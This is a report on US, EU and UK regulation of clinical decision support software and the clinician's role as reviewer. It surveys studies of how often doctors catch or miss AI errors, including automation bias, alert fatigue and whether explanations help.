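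The most persuasive evidence may come from inside the company. FDA says the government has used correspondence, marketing memoranda, admissions and statements made in training sessions as evidence in past cases. In a 1984 case over the Toftness Radiation Detector, the evidence included testimony that people had treated patients with it, along with the seller's training program and financial arrangements. For decision support, similar evidence might be a trainer telling nurses to skip the explanation, or a contract that bases the price on approvals per hour.

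Warning customers should not count against a maker. If a firm sent providers specific safety information to reduce the risk to patients receiving a drug for an unapproved use, FDA would not treat that as evidence of intent. By the same reasoning, a software company that noticed clinic B in its usage logs could write to the doctors and urge them to read the explanations. A cautious lawyer might still prefer the company not to look at the logs. Section 801.4 does not require it to monitor its customers, and FDA can't combine knowledge the company doesn't have with other evidence against it.

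Under section 801.4, a product's intended uses can change after the manufacturer has sold it, and a distributor or seller that intends different uses must supply labeling for them. So if a vendor of electronic health records resold the antibiotic program with automatic acceptance switched on, FDA could examine the vendor's intent as well as the original maker's. A clinic that switched on the same setting for its own doctors would be a user, not a seller, and the rule's examples don't include users.

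### Withdrawing the exclusion by order

If software is dangerous enough, FDA can undo its exclusion by final order without showing that the maker was insincere, under section 520(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (text available from GovInfo). This power covers decision support, electronic patient records and software that transfers or displays device data.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services must find that use of the function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". He or she must then publish a proposed order in the Federal Register, with the finding, the reasoning and the evidence behind it, and allow at least 30 days for public comment before issuing a final order or withdrawing the proposal. In making the finding, the Secretary must consider:

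- how likely and how severe the harm to patients would be if the function did not perform as intended;
- how far the maker intends the function to support a health care professional's clinical judgment;
- whether there is a "reasonable opportunity" for a professional to review the basis of the information or recommendation;
- the intended user and the user environment, such as whether a professional will use the software.

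This test is closer to an actual-review test than Criterion 4 is, because the finding concerns the consequences of *using* the software. If doctors everywhere approved a program's mistakes, patients would suffer the consequences even if the maker had sincerely hoped for careful review. But Congress did not tell the Secretary to consider whether doctors actually review anything. The third consideration is about the opportunity to review, which a doctor can have and not use. The "user environment" is a better basis for considering actual review. It could plausibly include a clinic so overbooked that nobody has time to read the software's explanations, although Congress's own example is only about who uses the software. The list doesn't appear to be exhaustive, so the Secretary could probably also consider data on how often clinicians miss errors.

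A few weeks after Congress passed the Cures Act, the law firm Akin Gump examined this power, which it calls a "claw back", in *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017). The firm describes the procedure as fairly cumbersome and doubts that it would allow a timely response to a particular concern. It also notes that the test is about safety, not effectiveness. The FDA would therefore find it hard to use this power against a program whose advice is neither much better nor much worse than none, even if every doctor in the country followed it.

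Akin Gump thought that FDA might find it easier to use the exception for Class III software, for which section 520(o) does not require a proposed order or comment period. FDA might argue that a program presents a "potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury", which could be easier to show than a reasonable likelihood of serious consequences. Or it might argue that there is too little information to conclude that the controls for lower-risk devices would make the program safe and effective, which would leave the maker to prove otherwise. Akin Gump conceded that this second argument was a potentially aggressive reading of the law. If FDA could always rely on a lack of information about software that it doesn't regulate, the exclusion would have little effect.

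No final order under section 520(o)(3) is known. FDA's January 2026 guidance describes the power in a footnote but mentions no order issued under it. FDA's 2024 report on excluded software lists the guidance documents and the rule through which the agency has interpreted the exclusions, and it lists no order either. Neither document was meant as a register of orders, so this doesn't prove that the power has never been used. But an order taking software out of the exclusion would have drawn attention, because the industry follows changes in FDA's wording closely.

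### What FDA cannot control and may not hear about

Even if FDA learned that the doctors in clinic B were approving recommendations unread, it could not order them to read the recommendations. States regulate the practice of medicine through their medical practice acts and other laws, while FDA regulates products. Section 396 of title 21 of the US Code bars FDA from interfering with a practitioner's use of a legally marketed device, and FDA explains in the Federal Register that the section codifies the agency's longstanding deference to providers' professional judgment. That rationale fits clinic B somewhat poorly, because the complaint there is that the doctors are not exercising professional judgment. But to establish that, FDA would have to assess the quality of each doctor's decisions, a kind of supervision it leaves to others.

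FDA can therefore act on clinic B only through the product. It has no regular source of information about how clinics use exempt products, not even the injury reports that makers of regulated devices must send it. If a patient in clinic B had a severe reaction to the wrong antibiotic, the clinic might record it as the result of a bad prescribing decision without mentioning the software.

Congress requires the Department of Health and Human Services to publish a report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software functions, including their effect on patient safety. The fourth, FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), covers the end of July 2022 to the end of July 2024. FDA interviewed outside experts, searched the peer-reviewed literature and adverse event reports, and invited public comments for a month. FDA had more information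 than it did for the earlier reports, and it again found more benefits than risks to patient safety and health.

That overall finding is some reassurance, but not much about clinicians' review, because it covers all five kinds of excluded software together, including appointment scheduling and fitness apps. Comparing documented benefits and risks also doesn't give a rate of harm, especially when the two are not equally likely to be documented. A developer has good reason to publish good results, while a doctor who approved a wrong recommendation without reading it may never find out. According to Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026), FDA acknowledged part of this problem in its 2024 report, noting that adverse events may be underrepresented because nobody has to report them for this software.

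FDA is now asking more directly about reviewers. In July 2026, FDA's *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions* (2026) invited comments for the next report. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026), FDA's topics of interest included oversight of software recommendations and monitoring for alert fatigue and overreliance. Comments were voluntary and due in about a month. A clinic like clinic B would have little reason to report that its doctors spend four seconds on each prescription, even if it had measured the time.

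Hospitals may not see a problem. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, told FDA that software recommendations are "only one of many inputs" to a provider's decision. The association wants FDA to make its policy on single recommendations permanent, and it approves of FDA keeping authority over software that replaces clinicians' decisions instead of supporting them. The letter contains no figures on how often clinicians reject a recommendation. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether a program is supporting or replacing clinicians' decisions in a given hospital.

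### Has FDA ever acted over a reviewer's role?

FDA is not known to have issued a warning letter in which its case depended on clinicians failing to review a program's recommendations. FDA issues many letters, so a recent one may have been missed, but the best-known dispute over the decision support guidance seems to have been about something else.

The letter concerned heart pump software. AGG's *There Must Be Some Misunderstanding*, a law firm article, describes it as a web-based portal and a remote link module that work with the control unit of a system that temporarily supports a patient's heart in critical care. The manufacturer had wrongly decided that the software was not a regulated device. This is apparently the letter to Abiomed covered by the trade publication Citeline, whose *Abiomed Letter Underscores Questions On FDA’s Clinical Decision Support Guidance* reports that it drew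 attention to the industry's complaint that the guidance was flawed and exceeded FDA's authority. AGG discusses both the four decision support criteria and the separate exclusion for software that only transfers or displays device data, which suggests that the dispute was over what kind of product this was. FDA can settle that from the product and its labeling, without observing how anyone uses it.

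FDA's choice of cases is understandable. An inspector needs the specifications to prove that a program analyses a signal from a heart monitor, but FDA would probably need internal emails, usage logs or a revealing advertisement to prove that the program's maker never meant doctors to review its advice. If FDA relied on what doctors did, it would also have to show that their behaviour reflected the maker's intent and not just their workload.

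### Clinic B's case

On the facts given, FDA would have a weak case that the maker's stated intent was a pretence. The designer sincerely wanted doctors to decide, the label instructs them to, and the program shows the basis for its choice. The doctors in clinic A appear to use the same product carefully, which is good evidence that its design allows for review. If the maker doesn't know about the four-second approvals in clinic B, they are barely relevant to its intent. If it does know, the 2021 proviso probably doesn't protect it, but one careless customer is still weak evidence of what a company intends for all its customers.

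The answer could change with the number of such customers. Suppose that 95 of the maker's 100 clinics behaved like clinic B, and the company knew this from its logs but renewed their contracts every year without changing anything. FDA could then cite the surgeons' gloves case, in which the court inferred the glove maker's intent partly from who the customers were and what they did. The software maker would reply that it had shown doctors the reasons for each recommendation and could not make them read those reasons. This would be a closer case, and the outcome might depend on whether the company had done anything that made careless approval easier or more profitable.

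A final order would be harder to justify. Clinic B's 99% acceptance rate is evidence of harm only if FDA also knows how often the program is wrong and what happens to the patients when it is. If the program picked the wrong drug in 1 case out of 100 and the doctors caught none of these errors, 100 patients would get the wrong antibiotic over 10,000 prescriptions. If most of them only needed a second course of tablets, the Secretary could hardly find serious consequences reasonably likely. The case would be much stronger if some had a recorded penicillin allergy that the program overlooked. The maker could still point out that its software supports the doctor's judgment and gives her a reasonable opportunity to review, which are two of the four considerations. An order would also apply to the software function everywhere it was used, so the maker would face device regulation for its sales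 to clinic A as well.

All this assumes that the program is excluded from the device definition, as a version with a ranked list of drugs could be. The version that names a single antibiotic is already a device, so FDA needs neither proof of pretence nor a final order. FDA could enforce the device requirements if it found that more than one antibiotic was clinically appropriate, or it could change its policy of enforcement discretion. FDA can therefore reach Clinic B most easily when the maker relies on that discretion.

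## How often do clinicians catch the software's mistakes?

In most of the experiments that allow an estimate, clinicians caught between a fifth and three-fifths of the software's wrong recommendations. They also rejected a fair amount of correct advice.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the software's error rate, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

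*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The errors that remain after a doctor's review include the software's errors that she missed and the errors that she introduced. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and the doctor catches 30% of its errors but overrides 2% of its correct recommendations. In 1,000 cases, the software makes 50 errors, of which she catches 15 and misses 35. She also rejects 19 of the 950 correct recommendations. The total is 54 errors, or 5.4%, which is four more than if she had approved everything unread.

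The formula assumes that the doctor corrects every error she catches and that every wrong override produces an error, but neither is always true. She may notice that an antibiotic is wrong and choose another wrong one, or reject the best drug for one that works nearly as well. The formula also weights all errors equally. A doctor who catches the few dangerous mistakes but sometimes swaps a good drug for a near equivalent may do a lot of good while raising the error rate.

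Review lowers the error rate only if *d*, the share of the program's errors that the doctor catches, is greater than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the program's error rate and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the doctor wrongly overrides. As the program gets more accurate, the doctor must catch a larger share of its errors or wrongly override fewer correct outputs for review to help. If the doctor wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs, they must catch more than 8% of the errors of a program that is wrong in 20% of cases, and more than 38% of the errors of one that is wrong in 5%. If the program is wrong in only 1% of cases, even a doctor who catches every error will raise the overall error rate.

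We can't tell which of the two hypothetical clinics' reviews serves patients better without knowing how often the antibiotic program is wrong. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, clinic A's doctors, who change 12% of its recommendations, will choose the wrong drug in at least 7% of cases, because even if they catch every error, their other changes will replace correct recommendations. Clinic B's doctors, who change 1%, will choose the wrong drug in 4% to 6% of cases. If the program is wrong in 20% of cases, clinic A's error rate could be as low as 8%, while clinic B's would be at least 19%.

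### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers often measure detection by planting errors themselves, so that they know which recommendations are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

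The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If the planted errors lowered accuracy only in the cases that contained them, physicians named the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases. That figure includes physicians who never looked at the advice.

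A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software hasn't necessarily followed it, since some cases mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors make the same mistake independently by hiding an AI assistant's suggestions in some consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all with hard diagnoses, and the assistant produced suggestions in every one. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 56% of cases if the suggestion was visible and in 39% if it was hidden, after statistical adjustment. The gap could be due to chance (*P* = .09). Taken at face value, it means that most of the shared errors would have happened even if the doctors hadn't seen the suggestions.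 At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Although the patient is affected the same way, anyone trying to improve review needs to distinguish doctors who were misled by the software from those who would have been wrong on their own, because more vigilance won't help the second group.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to show both kinds of failure. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered without help, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

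CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the physician had started with the right answer, and in 31 she kept it. In the other 44, she started with a wrong answer and ended with one. The detection rate was therefore 31 out of 92, or 34%. Most of the 61 errors that got through did so because the physician didn't know the right answer to begin with, and only 17 involved a physician giving up a correct answer.

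### Older experiments

Software was misleading doctors long before language models. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research on computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on scans. Wrong prompts from the software made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without it. The paper also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Accuracy was significantly worse when the advice was inaccurate, whichever label it had. Doctors may therefore be susceptible to bad advice in general, and a confident but mistaken colleague might mislead them in a similar way.

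*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8%, and very experienced readers 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time.

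### Why some studies report much lower figures

Other researchers report harm in only a few per cent of cases, but often that is a share of all cases, not just those in which the software was wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in front of them. In about 7% of assessments, inaccurate AI advice overturned an initially correct judgement. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier work in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates can't be subtracted from 100% to get a detection rate, because in most assessments either the AI's advice wasn't wrong or the expert's first judgement wasn't correct.

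*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted readings. In 32 of these (0.6%), a correct diagnosis became incorrect. This low rate reflects the quality of the software more than the vigilance of the pathologists, because the software's prediction was wrong in only 120 readings. Even if the pathologists had always followed it, they would have changed at most 120 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones.

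### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians who overrule software are often wrong to do so. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors and ten residents to diagnose 100 images of the ear, first alone and then three months later with the software's answer. For the main diagnosis, their unaided answer differed from the software's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. When they accepted the software's answer, in 395 of these, they were correct 96% of the time. When they rejected it, in the other 104, they were correct only 33 times. Junior residents did worst, and were correct in only 8 of the 48 cases where they rejected it.

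The lung pathologists seem to have had the same problem. Their final diagnosis was wrong in 460 readings, while the software was wrong in only 120. Unless the two counts use different standards, the pathologists went against a correct prediction at least 340 times.

Three studies provide all the figures the formula needs. Neither Chanda and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues state their rates in this form, but the rates can be calculated from the published counts.

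| Study | Software wrong | Errors that clinicians caught | Correct advice not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, skin questions | 12.5% | 34% | 10% |
| Yi and colleagues, ear images | 5% | 51–58% | 8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers | 30% | 46% | 18% |

In the skin and ear studies, the clinicians' final error rate was higher than the software's. Clinicians who override 8% of the correct recommendations from a program that is wrong in 5% of cases will raise the error rate even if they catch every mistake. Both programs still helped. With the software's answer, the junior residents' accuracy on the main diagnosis rose from 54.4% to 86.6%, and the professors' from 78.7% to 89.7%. Patients can be much better off when their doctor uses the software than when the same doctor works alone,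 even if the doctor is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Warnings that clinicians ignore

Clinicians can also dismiss warnings out of habit, a problem known as alert fatigue. Many have experienced it with pop-ups about drug interactions, where they see so many unhelpful warnings that they click past the useful one. Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from a different kind of alert, used in a network of Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health.

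Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the notes a clinician types during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds nothing wrong, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for serious ones. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it. This reverses the usual arrangement, since the clinician decides first and the software reviews the decision.

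*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who had the tool and clinicians who did not. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Several of the paper's authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the model. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct feedback. While setting the thresholds for the new version, Penda found that too many alerts quickly became a problem and could lead clinicians to ignore them.

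Clinicians still often did not follow the alerts in full. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool in the same network, in which a panel of family physicians examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. The panel rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their decisions clinically unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since so little of the advice was bad, in most of these cases clinicians must have failed to follow good advice in full.

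Ignoring a correct warning usually does less damage than following a wrong recommendation. If a clinician dismisses a correct alert, her patient gets the treatment she had already chosen, just as without the software. But if she switches from the right antibiotic to a wrong one on the software's advice, she harms a patient who would otherwise have been fine. The formula counts both as errors, although the software caused only the second.

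### Reviewing drafts

Clinicians seem to review the software's output much better when they can compare it with something they already know. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of nearly nine-tenths if both figures measure the same thing. A doctor who has just dictated a note knows what she said, so she can easily spot a wrong word. Missing content is harder to spot because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. Careful editing also takes time. In a simulation, clinicians spent a mean of 4.5 minutes on each draft.

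Newer tools listen to a consultation and write the note, and less is known about how well doctors check these notes. *From authoring to editing* points out that the safety of these tools depends on whether the reviewer is competent and whether the review actually happens, and that the published evidence addresses neither. Researchers have mostly measured how much time the tools save and how burdened clinicians feel.

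Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which clinicians can edit before sending. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. That is some evidence against rubber-stamping, at least among clinicians new to the tool. But the drafts tended to be longer than the clinicians' own replies, so many of the edits may have been cuts, and a clinician who shortens a draft or fixes its tone can still miss a dangerous sentence. Bitterman, a researcher quoted in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, calls keeping a human in the loop essential but says it "isn't a single solution", because providers could miss errors as they come to rely on the models more.

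Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs of copying in doctors' notes. Some patients used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell the notes on these patients from the notes on patients who had not used it, and they found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. One would also expect these results if the doctors had paid the chatbot little attention, or if it had suggested what they would have done anyway.

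### Experience, time and order

Detection rates vary a lot with the reviewer and the setting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

In the mammogram study, the most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, but they still missed over half. Among Rosbach's pathology experts, those with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Confidence while using the AI, however, was associated with more reliance, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked the AI's output. FDA's broad definition of a health care professional does not distinguish by experience.

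Time pressure has a more complicated effect than FDA's concern about urgent decisions suggests. Rosbach and colleagues put half of the assessments under time pressure. In those assessments, the experts did not abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did abandon one, their final estimate was further from the truth. They also gave the AI's figure more weight. Overall, the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the experts' own first estimate did.

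Speed alone is a poor guide to whether anyone has reviewed a recommendation. In the ear study, clinicians could take up to a minute per image, but the median was three seconds, both with and without the software. Clinic B's doctors took longer, with a median of four seconds, but reviewing an antibiotic program's recommendation requires reading its reasons, while an ear specialist may need only a glance at a picture.

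The order in which doctor and software give their opinions may also affect how often doctors catch errors, but the evidence is thin. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. That result concerns overall performance and does not show which order makes errors easier to catch. Chanda and Rosbach both had clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the software's. A doctor who opens the antibiotic program before thinking about the case has no answer of her own to defend, so she could well catch a smaller share of the software's errors than they did.

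### Do explanations help?

The experiments offer little support for the premise of Criterion 4, that clinicians depend less on a recommendation when they are shown its basis. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians with a systematically biased AI. *From model failure to system harm* reports that the biased advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that image-based explanations did not significantly protect them from following it.

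Chanda and colleagues found that when CORA was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited passages seemed to support CORA. If at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Apparent support also raised physicians' adoption of correct advice from 34% to 77%. They were clearly paying attention to the evidence, which helped them except when a passage on the right topic seemed to prove a wrong answer.

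These physicians reviewed the basis of each recommendation about as thoroughly as anyone could expect under Criterion 4. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, and the physicians could not continue until they had judged every passage. Review in a busy clinic is unlikely to be as thorough. Yet the physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the evidence looked good. So even an actual-review test could be met while clinicians missed most of the errors, if it required only that they had read the explanation.

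The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. Some errors may have been more plausible than others, which would have made them both easier to find support for and harder to resist. But other work they cite is consistent with their result. In one study, heatmaps highlighting parts of an image made radiologists quicker to defer to an AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. In another, people reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers included citations, even randomly chosen ones.

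Telling clinicians how reliable a recommendation is may help them more than giving them reasons to believe it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic-light rating was an average of ratings by three other language models, so part of the gain may have come from those models catching the errors for the physicians.

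### Does long use erode skill?

A detection rate measured when a hospital installs a program may change over time. Doctors might learn where the software goes wrong and catch more of its errors, or they might get out of practice at making the judgement themselves.

Clinicians can correct the software's mistakes only if they notice them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment which suggests that this is harder than it sounds. In the experiment, 105 physicians were asked to treat 60 fictitious patients, one after another. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, so they had enough evidence to see that the labels were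 wrong.

Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment with a useless drug, physicians failed to realise that it did not work. Trusting the labels contributed to the problem by reducing the evidence against them, since a doctor who rarely treats "less sensitive" patients rarely sees them recover on the drug. In practice, doctors usually learn less about how their patients fared than the physicians in these experiments did, and learn it later.

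Korom and colleagues report that in the Nairobi clinics, the share of visits in which the clinician's first entry triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. They take this as a sign that clinicians were improving their own practice. The clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid the alert, though patients would still benefit if that meant recording vital signs they used to leave out. Either way, the clinicians were learning from a tool that flagged problems with decisions they had already made, and doctors get less practice when a program makes the decision first.

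There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill when they use the software. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skill, and they call for research into designs that would prevent this. Yi and colleagues raise the same concern about trainees, but their study could not test it. A junior doctor who has always had the software's answer might never acquire the judgement needed to catch its mistakes, and a study comparing doctors before and after they started using the software would miss this.

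### From test cases to ordinary practice

Most of these detection rates come from written cases or single images, and rates in a real clinic could be higher or lower. One reason to expect lower rates is that errors are rarer in practice. The mammogram readers saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases and the Pakistani physicians in 3 of 6, which gave them plenty of chances to become suspicious. A doctor whose program is wrong once in a hundred prescriptions may go weeks without seeing an error. Study participants also know that researchers are studying them, and they don't have patients waiting.

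In practice, a doctor can catch an error by examining the patient, ordering a test, asking a colleague or waiting a day to see what happens. The skin and ear studies allowed none of this. A patient with a known penicillin allergy may well speak up when she hears the name of the drug, a check that written cases lack. Researchers also choose hard cases on purpose, as Cusacovich and colleagues did, and planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the software's own.

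Field studies avoid these problems but have trouble detecting harm. The randomised trial in Nairobi followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the range extended from nearly halving the odds to slightly raising them. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death would require more than 100,000 patients. A single clinic is therefore very unlikely to learn from its patients' outcomes whether its doctors are catching the software's errors.

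## How do Europe, Britain and Australia treat the human reviewer?

In the European Union, software that advises a doctor about a particular patient is generally a medical device, even if the doctor reviews every recommendation. The British regulator takes a similar view. Australia exempts some of this software from registration, but device law still covers it. Like the FDA, all three look mainly at what the maker intends the product to do. European and British data protection law, by contrast, gives people rights against significant decisions that a computer makes alone. To determine whether a computer decided alone, regulators and courts have to look at what the human contributed.

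### Snitem and the doctor who can say no

France used to require national certification for software that helps doctors write prescriptions. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, and the manufacturer Philips France challenged the requirement. They wanted the software to count as a medical device, because a company can sell a CE-marked device throughout the EU without further national approval. American software companies have usually argued that their software is not a device, because device status would add to their duties.

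In Snitem (case C-329/16), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the companies (*Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, 2017). Garnier explains in *Why the EU Considers Prescription Support Software a Medical Device* that prescription software is a medical device if one of its functions uses data about a particular patient to detect problems such as contraindications, even if the software doesn't act on the patient's body. Functions that only store or transmit data remain outside device law, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated functions.

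This software was a device even though a doctor could ignore every warning it produced. In the United States, by contrast, a program that warns of drug interactions and shows its sources can qualify for the exclusion.

Minssen, Mimler and Mak's *When does stand-alone software qualify as a medical device* discusses Snitem as the Court's first decision on the subject. The Court was interpreting an older directive, which the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has since replaced. The MDR still defines a device by the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation, so the Court's reasoning should still apply.

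### Rule 11

The doctor's role matters more when regulators decide how strictly to control a device. The MDR has four risk classes. For most devices in Class I, the lowest, manufacturers can declare for themselves that they have met the requirements. For Classes IIa, IIb and III, they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority.

Rule 11 of the MDR puts software in Class IIa if its maker intends it to provide information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". The software moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software is therefore ordinarily assessed under Rule 11 because someone may read its output and then decide, whereas under the US criteria that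 is part of the case for an exemption.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators, has issued guidance that takes some account of the human reviewer. It combines Rule 11 with the international risk grid that FDA proposed to use in 2019 and later dropped. For patients in a critical condition, software that diagnoses or treats belongs in Class III, software that drives clinical management in Class IIb, and software that only informs it in Class IIa. A clinician's involvement can therefore lower a product's class by two steps, but a notified body must still review the product. The reduction depends on how the manufacturer intends the software to be used, since nobody assigns a separate class to each hospital.

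The hypothetical antibiotic program would be at least a Class IIa device in both clinics, whether it named one drug or ranked several. Its manufacturer would also have to consider clinic B's behaviour, because the MDR requires manufacturers to control the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and to collect data on how their devices perform after sale. It is debatable whether approving a recommendation unread is misuse, but decades of research on automation bias would make it hard for a manufacturer to claim that it was unforeseeable.

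### The proposal to relax Rule 11

Manufacturers have long complained about Rule 11. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, its current wording leaves virtually no medical software in Class I. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December, would change that as part of a wider revision of device law. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports in *Medical devices*, a European Parliament briefing, that an evaluation of the current rules found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks.

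Baker McKenzie (2025) expects the new classification rules to put some software in lower classes. It says the main benefit for devices that reach Class I would be avoiding assessment by a notified body. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, said the aim was to match a program's class more closely to its clinical risk.

The proposal was not yet law when Gleiss Lutz described it in 2026, and no adopted version is known, so the present Rule 11 still applies. If the EU adopts the change, a reviewing clinician might become the first outside check on more products, as in the United States. But Class I software would still be a device, so its manufacturer would still have to report serious incidents and monitor performance. The US exclusion removes both duties.

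### Britain

Britain left the EU before the MDR took full effect, so the regulations in Great Britain still derive from the older directives (Northern Ireland follows the MDR). These regulations place much stand-alone software in Class I. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually treats decision support as a device if it applies automated reasoning, which may be as simple as a calculation. Software that only supplies reference information may not be regulated as a device, because the professional ultimately relies on her own knowledge.

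Under the MHRA's guidance on stand-alone software, a program that calculates a result or interprets data may be a device if the professional does not review the raw data. FDA's criteria have no such condition. Despite its wording, the condition is more likely a prediction about how professionals will use a type of product than a test of actual review, since the MHRA has to classify software before it can observe its use on any particular ward. It still allows for the possibility that clinicians will rely on an output without checking the data behind it.

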